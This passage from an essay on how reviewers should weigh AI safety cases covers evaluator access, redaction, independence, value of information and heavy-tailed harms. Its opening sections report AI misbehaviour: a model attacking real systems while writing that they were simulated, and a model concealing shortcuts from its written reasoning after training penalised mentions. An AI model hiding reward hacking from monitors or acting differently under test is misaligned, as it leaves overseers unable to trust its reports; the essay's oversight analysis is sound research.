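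METR suggested testing whether a model can tell evaluations from real use, preferably after training it to do so. If the model still did no better than chance, the reviewer could set aside the concern that it behaves differently under test. If it did well, the reviewer would know only that such behavior is possible. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer, either. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, so a model may behave worse when it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

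Reading the model's reasoning can reveal behaviour that it would otherwise hide, but training can spoil this evidence as well. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

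Those two percentages are values of q. Before the error, a model that took a shortcut had an 11.2% chance of not mentioning it in its reasoning, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcut could cut the odds of one by up to a factor of nine. After the error, it could cut them by less than a factor of three. A reviewer who did not know about the error would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and become more confident, even though she had reason to become less confident.

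Developers can try to measure q by planting bad behaviour in models and seeing whether auditors find it. Anthropic's auditors found the behaviours it had planted, but METR thought the result might be overstated because those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. The test gave a low q for models with crude faults and left q unknown for models with subtle ones.

### What access buys

A reviewer who can see internal records has a better chance of noticing when reassuring evidence is wrong. During METR's 2025 review, for example, Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. The mistake seems to have come from a misunderstanding between Anthropic staff, so outsiders who had only the original answer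 could not have detected it.

METR still had to take much on trust. Part of the argument rested on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Its conclusion that the risk was low therefore deserves more weight from a reader who already trusts Anthropic to answer honestly.

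A year later Anthropic offered outsiders much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the private evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

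OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, another evaluator, are more restrictive in one respect. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers wouldn't otherwise know to be sceptical about what was left out.

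Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and also the claim that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The first claim depends heavily on the second, since a clean record is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed an attempt.

### How redaction affected the November 2026 assessment

METR's published estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed the limits of private access. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen staff, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They did not test unreleased models themselves, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,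 Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis found a 1.9-fold speedup, and other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to messier work. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

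Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

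Redaction had mattered much less in METR's earlier work than in November 2026, when METR had to tell readers that they were missing most of what mattered. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance, and only two affected its assessment of the claims. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 the same year, its researcher Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. In both cases, METR could assure readers that they were missing nothing important.

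Outsiders can therefore trust the hidden evidence only as much as they trust METR. The relevant q is the probability that METR would have reached the same conclusion if that conclusion were false. Fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of internal data make a careless mistake less likely, but no other researcher can repeat the analysis to find a subtle one. McCandlish may be right about the commercial harm, but the evidence is still weaker for everyone who can't see it.

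A companion paper shows what an outsider misses. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa recounts, put the central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with these figures, but it would have been equally consistent with a figure of 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then, which would have been hard to guess from the public version.

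### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues unequivocally that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors, METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw. Gyges estimates that the free use of models METR accepts from AI companies is worth millions of dollars, and also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

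The essay also complains that METR is much smaller and less powerful than Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, whereas Anthropic employs thousands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, a power that banks don't have over their supervisors.

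Part of this criticism applies to auditors, and METR has not claimed to be one. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model and that its priority was developing the science of evaluation. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, so METR is not its only check.

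The best reply is probably METR's own findings that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and had understated its acceleration. An evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to write that. This is real but limited evidence of independence, because both this review and the one in 2025 agreed with the company on the most important question, whether the risk was low. An evaluator who wanted to keep its access could criticise the details and still accept the conclusion. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells a developer that its model is too dangerous to use.

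Like the other factors in this section, an evaluator's independence matters because it affects how likely an unsafe model's case is to be accepted. If a friendly evaluator would accept such a case 30% of the time, its acceptance can cut the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of 3.3. If the developer can approach three such evaluators and publish whichever verdict it likes best, an unsafe model has a 66% chance of getting at least one acceptance, assuming they judge independently, and the maximum factor falls to 1.5. Having someone else choose the evaluator would help, as would requiring the developer to name the evaluator in advance and publish its verdict either way.

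An evaluator does not need the power to stop a release to judge correctly whether a model is safe, and having that power does not prevent her from being fooled by a well-chosen set of results. But it does make good evidence easier to get, because a reviewer who can refuse a safety case can insist on the records she wants. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

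## Deciding whether another check is worth its cost

Gathering more evidence takes money and staff time and often causes a delay, so even a reviewer who can insist on any record has to stop at some point. She should request another check if it will improve her decision enough to justify the money, time and delay. She can estimate the improvement in advance if she can say how likely each result is and what she would do after seeing it.

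### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a check instead of before it, not counting the cost of the check. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to calculate it for business decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. They complained that statisticians treated figures like 95% with "superstitious awe".

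Suppose the reviewer would accept the case if she had to decide today. A check catches a share c of unsafe models and wrongly fails a share f of safe ones, and she will refuse if the model fails. As before, p is the chance of being unsafe, B is the benefit of the release and L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model. With probability pc, the model is unsafe and the check catches it. That saves her L − B, because refusing avoids the loss but also gives up the benefit. With probability (1 − p)f, the model is safe but fails anyway, which costs her B. The check is therefore worth

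pc(L − B) − (1 − p)fB.

If this is negative, the check is worth nothing, because she would do better to ignore a failure.

In the example release, p is 0.5%, B is $100 million and L is $10 billion. A perfect check would catch every unsafe model and never fail a safe one, so it would be worth 0.005 × $9.9 billion, or $49.5 million. No real check or set of checks can be worth more than that.

If a check catches 60% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, catching unsafe models is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $9.9 billion, or $29.7 million. Wrongly failing safe ones costs 0.995 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $5.0 million. The check is worth the difference, about $24.7 million, even though the case met the 1% standard before she ran it.

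In a 1966 essay reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined buying perfect information from a clairvoyant. In his example, a company bidding for a contract doesn't know what the work will cost or what its lowest rival will bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company can use it to decide what to bid. A reviewer should likewise look for the facts that would change her verdict, which may not be the ones she is least sure of.

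Whether a check can change the verdict also depends on the stakes. If an unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm, the standard would be 10%. A failed check would raise the reviewer's figure from 0.5% to 5.7%, so she would accept anyway. If the harm were $50 billion, the standard would be 0.2%, and a pass would lower her figure only to 0.21%, so she would refuse anyway. This check is worth something only if the harm is between about $1.8 billion and $47 billion. Above that range, she needs a stronger check or several of them.

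*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that rely on stored facts. For example, an agent that saved a customer's address sixty days ago can post routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If a mistake would be serious enough, confirmation from an unreliable source can't justify going ahead, so the agent should decline without checking. In a simulation, choosing checks this way cut the cost of checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy, and neither method let a harmful action through.

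### Good's theorem

If a check is free, can it ever be better not to look? The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that it can't, at least in expected value. The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Here are the reviewer's two options in the example release, with the expected value of each divided according to what the 60% check will show:

| | The model passes | The model fails | Total |
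|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$74.7 million | −$24.7 million | +$50.0 million |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides now, she has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth $50 million. If she waits for the result, she can choose the better entry in each column, which gives her $74.7 million plus zero. The best entries from the columns can never add up to less than the best row. Write v(a, e) for the probability of result e times the expected value of option a given that result. Then

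Σ_e max_a v(a, e) ≥ max_a Σ_e v(a, e).

If the same option is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the check is worth nothing. Otherwise, the check has a positive value.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this idea before Good, on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The pages were published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

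The proof needs several assumptions besides the evidence being free. One is that checking doesn't change the thing being checked. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tells Abbott he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Safety tests can have the same defect. If test questions leak into the training data for the model's next version, they will be less useful for testing that version.

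She must also respond sensibly to the result, know in advance that she will, and have definite probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a reviewer who will say only that the chance the system is unsafe is between 0.2% and 3%.

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem fails even for ideally rational people. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to find out who the murderer is, even for free, because knowing would spoil the novel. In another example, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window before picking one. This example is far-fetched, but a developer who knows which checks a reviewer will run can prepare for them in much the same way.

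If free evidence does harm, it is probably because the reviewer is wrong about how good the check is. Suppose she puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 1.5%, so she would refuse without the check. She believes the check catches 60% of unsafe models, but the developer has trained the model against it, and it now fails 5% of all models at random. If the model passes, she will lower her estimate to 0.64% and accept. She therefore values the check at $34 million. But a pass is no evidence of safety, so the chance is still 1.5%, and accepting loses $50 million on average. Since the model will pass 95% of the time, using the check costs her about $48 million on average.

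### How many checks to buy

After one pass, the reviewer can repeat the calculation with her new figure. If further checks are equally good, and independent of one another, the results are:

| Check | Chance of being unsafe beforehand | If the model fails | If it passes | Value of this check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50% | 5.7% | 0.21% | $24.7 million | $49.5 million |
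| Second | 0.21% | 2.5% | 0.089% | $7.6 million | $20.9 million |
| Third | 0.089% | 1.06% | 0.037% | $0.3 million | $8.8 million |
| Fourth | 0.037% | 0.45% | 0.016% | 0 | $3.7 million |

After a model passes one check, the chance that it is unsafe is (0.005 × 0.4) / (0.005 × 0.4 + 0.995 × 0.95), or 0.21%. In a second check, catching unsafe models is worth 0.0021 × 0.6 × $9.9 billion, or about $12.5 million. Wrongly failing safe ones still costs $5.0 million, which leaves about $7.6 million.

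After each pass, fewer unsafe models remain to be caught, so another check brings less benefit, while the cost of false alarms stays at about $5 million. By the third check, the benefit and that cost are nearly equal. By the fourth, even a failure would leave the chance of being unsafe at 0.45%, below the 1% standard, so she would accept whatever the result. If each check costs $1 million and she will refuse after any failure, she should stop after two.

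The cost of a check includes the delay it causes. In the example, delaying the release by three months reduced its benefit by $20 million, so a one-month delay would cost roughly $6.7 million. A second check that took a month and had a price of $1 million would therefore cost about $7.7 million in total, slightly more than it would be worth.

### Checks with the same blind spot

The second check is worth much less if it tends to miss the same models as the first. Out of 100,000 cases like the example release, 500 involve an unsafe model. The first check catches 300 and misses 200. If the second check is independent, it catches 60% of those 200, or 120.

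But suppose that 20% of unsafe models, or 100 of the 500, have a kind of flaw that neither check can detect. To catch 60% overall, the first check must catch 300 of the other 400, so it misses 100 detectable models and all 100 undetectable ones. The second check can catch only 75 of those 200, and it still wrongly fails about 4,700 safe models. Its value drops from $7.6 million to $2.8 million.

| Share of unsafe models that neither check can detect | Value of the second check after a pass |
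|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| 10% | $5.5 million |
| 20% | $2.8 million |
| 30% | 0 |

At 30%, the second check catches so few unsafe models that a failure is nearly always a false alarm, and the reviewer would be right to ignore it. The first check catches 60% of unsafe models in every row, so its value stays at $24.7 million. A reviewer who knows only how well each check performs by itself can't tell which row applies.

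A weaker check of a different kind may be worth more than repeating the first. If the first check has a 20% blind spot, a weaker one that caught half of the remaining unsafe models, including half of those the first could never have detected, would be worth about $5.5 million, nearly twice as much as repeating the first.

### Looking more than one check ahead

So far the reviewer has judged each check as if it would be her last. This common shortcut can mislead her badly after a failure. Suppose the model passes the first check and fails the second. The chance that it is unsafe is now 2.5%, so she would refuse. A third check looks worthless, because even a pass would lower that chance only to 1.06%, just above the standard. A reviewer who looks only one check ahead will therefore refuse at once.

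If the model passed two more checks, however, her figure would fall to 0.45% and she could accept. The model has about an 88% chance of passing both, and being able to accept if it does is worth $48.8 million on average. The two checks together cost at most $2 million, so they are worth running as a pair, although either one alone would be worth nothing.

This differs from letting a developer repeat a test until the model passes, because the failure stays in her calculation and it takes extra passes to outweigh it. The calculation still depends on the checks being independent. She should also find out why the model failed before she pays for another check, because no number of passes can outweigh a failure such as producing a working recipe for a nerve agent.

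Looking further ahead also changes the advice to stop after two passes. By itself, a third check is worth only $0.3 million. But if the model failed it, a pass on a fourth could reverse the resulting refusal, and that option raises the third check's value to about $2.9 million. Buying the third check, and the fourth if needed, costs about $1.05 million on average, since she would need the fourth only about one time in twenty. So she should buy the third check unless she has to treat a failure as final.

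In Howard's bidding problem, too, two pieces of information were worth more together than the sum of their separate values, though only slightly. Knowing the company's own cost was worth 1/96 of a unit of profit and knowing the rival's bid was worth 27/96, but knowing both was worth 29/96.

A full solution would consider every possible sequence of checks, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) proposed a compromise for programs that help doctors diagnose disease. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests from best to worst and calculates the value of doing the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the program recommends the first test in the list and starts again once the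 result is in. Heckerman and colleagues noted that there was little research on how much accuracy a program loses by looking only one test ahead. In one earlier study, of congenital heart disease, looking only one test ahead had not made a program's diagnoses significantly less accurate.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a more general version of this problem in 1984. They argued that a very small amount of information is often worth nothing, because it doesn't change beliefs enough to change a decision. Whitmeyer (2024) replies in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that even a small amount has some value if people choose the information that is most useful for the decision. For example, a cheap test that is certain to move the reviewer's estimate from 0.5% to either 0.49% or 0.51% is useless to her. An equally cheap test with a 1% chance of settling the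 question is worth about $495,000, or 1% of the value of a perfect check.

This affects how she should divide her time. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell studied how to spend a limited budget on finding the best of several options. They found that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. Similarly, a reviewer with ten days and ten doubtful claims may learn more from spending five days on each of two claims than one day on each of the ten, if a single day is too short to change her mind about any of them.

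### Wald's test for a stream of results

A reviewer who tests a filter with thousands of requests can't do a separate cost-benefit calculation before each request. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced what is now the standard method for results that arrive one at a time.

Suppose the chat model's developer says its filter lets through one forbidden request in 1,000, and the reviewer suspects the true rate is one in 100. She will tolerate a 5% chance of rejecting the filter if the developer is right and a 1% chance of accepting it if she is right. She keeps a running likelihood ratio for her suspected rate against the developer's, starting at 1. Each forbidden request the filter stops multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each one it lets through multiplies it by 10.

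Under Wald's rule, she rejects the filter if the ratio rises to (1 − 0.01)/0.05, or 19.8, accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.01/(1 − 0.05), or 0.0105, and otherwise keeps testing. She will accept the filter after 504 requests if it stops them all, and she needs about 255 more for each one it lets through. She rejects it if it lets two through in the first 180.

This test takes about 640 requests on average if the filter is as good as the developer says, and fewer than 300 if it is as bad as she suspects. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 1,000. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* reports that the test typically reduces the number of observations by a factor of two to three.

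The 5% and 1% limits in this example are arbitrary. If every request costs the same and each kind of mistake has a fixed cost, the rule with the lowest expected total cost also has two limits, which she can calculate from those costs. She keeps testing until the chance of being unsafe falls outside those limits.

The test is best when only two failure rates are plausible. If the filter lets through one request in 300, the ratio may stay between the limits for a long time, so she would also set a maximum number of requests.

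### The weight of the evidence

Two reviewers may both put the chance that a system is unsafe at 0.5% and still disagree about whether to keep checking, because one may have more evidence for that estimate than the other. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a judgment its "weight" and treated it as separate from the probability. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but it adds weight either way.

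Suppose the first reviewer has spent two months on the example release and has confirmed that the developer tested the same filter it plans to ship. Her remaining doubt is whether people will use the model in ways nobody has thought of, and none of the available checks could resolve it.

The second reviewer has read only the developer's summary. He thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer tested a different version of the filter, in which case he would put the chance of being unsafe at 8%. Otherwise he would put it at about 0.105%. His overall figure is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.105%, which is also about 0.5%.

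Both reviewers would accept the safety case if they had to decide today. But the second reviewer could compare the two filters in an afternoon. There is a 5% chance that the filters differ, in which case accepting would lose $700 million on average, so the comparison is worth $35 million to him. The first reviewer has already done it and has no other check worth doing. Anyone who reads only "0.5%" in their reports will miss this difference, so a reviewer who publishes a probability should also say which checks she has not done and how much each could change the probability.

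Keynes admitted that he saw no clear principle for deciding how much weight of evidence is enough. The value of information supplies one, although it does not always increase or decrease with weight. Another 10,000 clean requests of the same kind would add to the second reviewer's evidence but probably wouldn't change his decision. The afternoon's comparison, by contrast, could reverse his decision while adding very little evidence. A reviewer who knows almost nothing should also stop checking if there is no practical way to learn more.

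### Rules people use instead

Reviewers rarely calculate any of this. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommended formal methods only for the parts of a problem where the decision-maker expects them to be worth the effort, and thought it proper to settle many questions informally. Most organisations follow a simpler rule, which works well to the extent that its decisions match those a cost-benefit analysis would give.

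The simplest approach is to set a fixed budget or deadline. This works reasonably well when cases are alike and experience has shown roughly when further checks stop being worthwhile. It also prevents a reviewer from postponing a difficult verdict indefinitely. In the example release, a budget of $2 million would pay for two checks, which is close to the right number if the model passes both. If it fails the second, the budget runs out just when two more checks would be worth $48.8 million. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by reserving some money and time for cases where a model fails a check.

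Other reviewers work through a checklist and stop at the end. That is sensible if every check is cheap and any bad result could change the verdict, as with a pilot's checks before take-off. A long list of expensive tests is harder to justify. After three passes on the example release, a reviewer with four checks on her list would still run the fourth, although its result could not change her decision. She might also finish the list after an early failure so serious that no later result could make the case acceptable. And she would stop at the end even if the tests had made her suspect a problem the list doesn't cover. The rule that no credible doubt should remain is better in this respect, because it covers only doubts that could change the decision, but it doesn't account for the cost of resolving them.

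Nuclear regulators use risk-based sampling. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation examine only selected parts of a safety case, giving priority to those that matter most for safety or that are new or unusual. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects samples, and grades any problem it finds by how much it raises the chance of damage to the reactor core. A problem that adds less than one in a million per year to that chance is graded green, and one that adds more than one in ten thousand is graded red. Plants with worse grades get more inspections.

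This comes closer to the cost-benefit rule than a budget or a checklist does. The inspectors look where a fault would do the most harm, and they look harder after bad news, when the next check is often most useful. The weakness is that somebody has to estimate the risks first. If the estimates come from the plant's own analysis, the inspectors will probably miss whatever the plant's analysts missed. Nuclear engineers can use decades of operating experience to decide what matters, but reviewers of AI models have very little, so the reviewers have more reason to spend part of their time checking things that seem unimportant.

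Financial auditors have the most explicit rule. They first set a level of "materiality", the size of error that could influence people who rely on the accounts, and plan their work to find errors at least that large. This is close to the idea that information matters only if it could change a decision. They then use the audit-risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

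Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. An auditor who wants an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, can allow a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. The auditor has to test more when the company's controls are weaker.

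The model works well enough when audits are similar and testing is fairly cheap, but someone using it to review an AI safety case would face several problems. The 5% is the chance that the accounts are wrong and nobody notices. The chance that they are wrong once the tests have found nothing is higher, at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7%. The multiplication also assumes that each safeguard fails independently, which is unlikely if the managers who falsified the accounts also run the controls. Materiality is harder to apply too, because a trivial but deceptive act by an AI model may be a sign of a much larger problem.

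The model also doesn't account for how much the next check costs or what it could save. With a target of 1%, it would require no further checks of the example release, because the chance that the release is unsafe is already 0.5%. The reviewer would accept the case without running a check that costs $1 million and is worth $24.7 million.

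## When the worst outcomes dominate the expected loss

The calculations for the example release have used a single figure, $10 billion, for the harm an unsafe model would do. Disasters vary in size, so that figure has to be an average, and the standard of acceptance depends on it. When harm is heavy-tailed, the largest cases are rare but make up much of the expected loss. The average is then a poor guide because it depends mostly on events that nobody has seen, unlike the average car repair bill, which no single repair is large enough to change much.

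### How the average grows

The usual model of heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution. Suppose an unsafe model always does at least $1 billion of harm. The chance that it does more than some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = ($1 billion / x)^α,

where α is the tail index. The lower the index, the heavier the tail. At index 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. At index 1, it is only ten times less likely, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does every later step. The total never stops growing. Above index 1, the average is α/(α − 1) times the minimum loss. With a benefit of $100 million, B/L gives these standards:

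| Tail index | Average loss | Standard of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 5% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 1.01 | $101 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 or below | infinite | 0 |

The reviewer puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.5%, so she would accept the safety case at index 1.1 and refuse it at 1.01. The difference comes from rare, extreme losses. The median loss from an unsafe model is almost the same at both indexes, $1.88 billion at 1.1 and $1.99 billion at 1.01. Even at 1.1, half of the average loss comes from losses above $1 trillion, which only one unsafe model in 2,000 would cause.

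### Why more data may not help

Suppose the reviewer had a record of 100 such disasters, drawn from a distribution with index 1.1. There is a 95% chance that none of them cost more than $1 trillion. Because losses above that size make up half the true average, she would most likely underestimate the average from her record.

When losses have finite variance, the error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, n, so halving it takes four times as much data. When the tail index, α, is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α−1)/α). At an index of 1.1, the exponent is −1/11, so halving the error takes about 2,000 (2^11) times as much data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the law of large numbers as working "extremely slowly" in this range. In one of its examples, also at an index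 of 1.1, a sample of a hundred million still counts as small. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes a measure of how large a sample each distribution requires, because researchers often rely on the law of large numbers when their samples are too small for it to apply.

She could instead estimate the tail index and calculate the average from it. This uses the data better, but with 100 disasters, the 95% range for the index would still be about 0.88 to 1.32. The average could be anything from $4 billion to infinity, and the standard anything from 2.4% to zero. She would need data on more than 450 disasters costing at least $1 billion each to rule out an index of 1. She would also have to assume that the largest losses follow the same curve as the smaller ones.

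### Evidence about AI harms

Nobody has a record like that for AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, covers about 1,500 incidents and rates each for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. But the ratings only put harms in order of severity. A harm with a higher rating might be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, and the tail index depends on how much worse it is.

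*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident seem to be rising. It predicts still larger losses, from wrongful-death lawsuits among other things, and warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. Although this is a forecast, the trends behind it should worry a reviewer who looks only at failure rates, because expected loss can grow even as the failure rate falls.

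*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average estimated a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from people acting on false beliefs, if developers and governments carried on as usual. This figure isn't enough to estimate a tail index, which requires probabilities for at least two levels of harm. For example, if experts gave a 10% chance of losses above $1 billion and a 5% chance of losses above $10 billion, the implied index would be about 0.3, because a tenfold increase in size only halved the probability.

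There is also reason to expect heavy-tailed losses, because a fault in a widely used model can harm every customer on the same day, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, whereas a careless employee harms one company. This argument doesn't establish how heavy the tail is, so a reviewer should probably treat the tail index as unknown and check whether her verdict would still hold if the index were below 1.

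### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued that this kind of uncertainty can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis however much data there is. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. If we know its mean and spread, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate them from ten observations, the chance rises to about one in 2,000, because the true spread may be larger than our estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a heavy tail. With a hundred observations, the chance is still about five times the bell curve's figure, and the gap widens for more extreme outcomes. Weitzman proved that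 the tail also becomes heavy for a very wide class of starting distributions and any finite number of observations.

People value an extra dollar more as they get poorer. In Weitzman's model, as the scale of a possible disaster grows, its probability falls as a power of the scale, but the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the amount society should give up today for one more certain unit of future consumption grows without bound, unless there is a limit to how bad things can get.

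Nobody can lose more than everything, so the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's model comes from the value it places on the last few dollars. The B/L formula counts every dollar equally, so its expected loss L is infinite only if the losses have a tail index of 1 or below. In either case, an infinite L means the acceptable chance that the model is unsafe is zero, and no finite amount of evidence can bring the chance that low. If the release would otherwise go ahead, any check with some chance of catching an unsafe model is worth any price. But if the reviewer can refuse the release, she has to do so regardless of what an imperfect check shows, so the same check is worth nothing to her.

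Weitzman did not recommend following the theorem that far, and wondered whether taking it too literally would "freeze all progress". He wanted to shift the burden of proof onto analysts who leave out the tail. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, though he had a hunch that climate change was the worst. A danger is less worrying if people have long experience of it, as astronomers have with asteroids, or if some principle limits the damage. For example, he thought genes from modified crops were unlikely to take over in the wild, because natural selection had already acted on countless mutations. On these tests, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, since there is little experience of it and no known principle that limits the damage.

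### Putting a limit on the loss

The best-known reply is that losses have a limit. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagined that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay this even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies would not pay it, so the value of avoiding ruin must be finite.

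*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) showed that the infinity disappears once the value of an extra dollar has a maximum, however heavy the tail. A thin tail can then justify more precaution than a heavy one. The paper compared two distributions of future warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at any warming below about 10°C, preventing warming has a larger benefit under the thin-tailed distribution, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks only about the end of the world may overlook a fairly likely $5 billion disaster.

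Nordhaus also studied the severity of economic collapses, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For falls in output of more than about 15%, he estimated a tail index of 4.2, which means an economy is about 19 times less likely to shrink to a quarter of its size than to half. For the very worst collapses, the index was about 2.4. Both figures are too high for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. But the worst cases in his data were mostly wars and commodity shocks in single countries, which other countries survived and could help to repair. These cases provide little evidence about a failure that strikes everywhere at once, and historical data cannot include a disaster that left nobody to record it.

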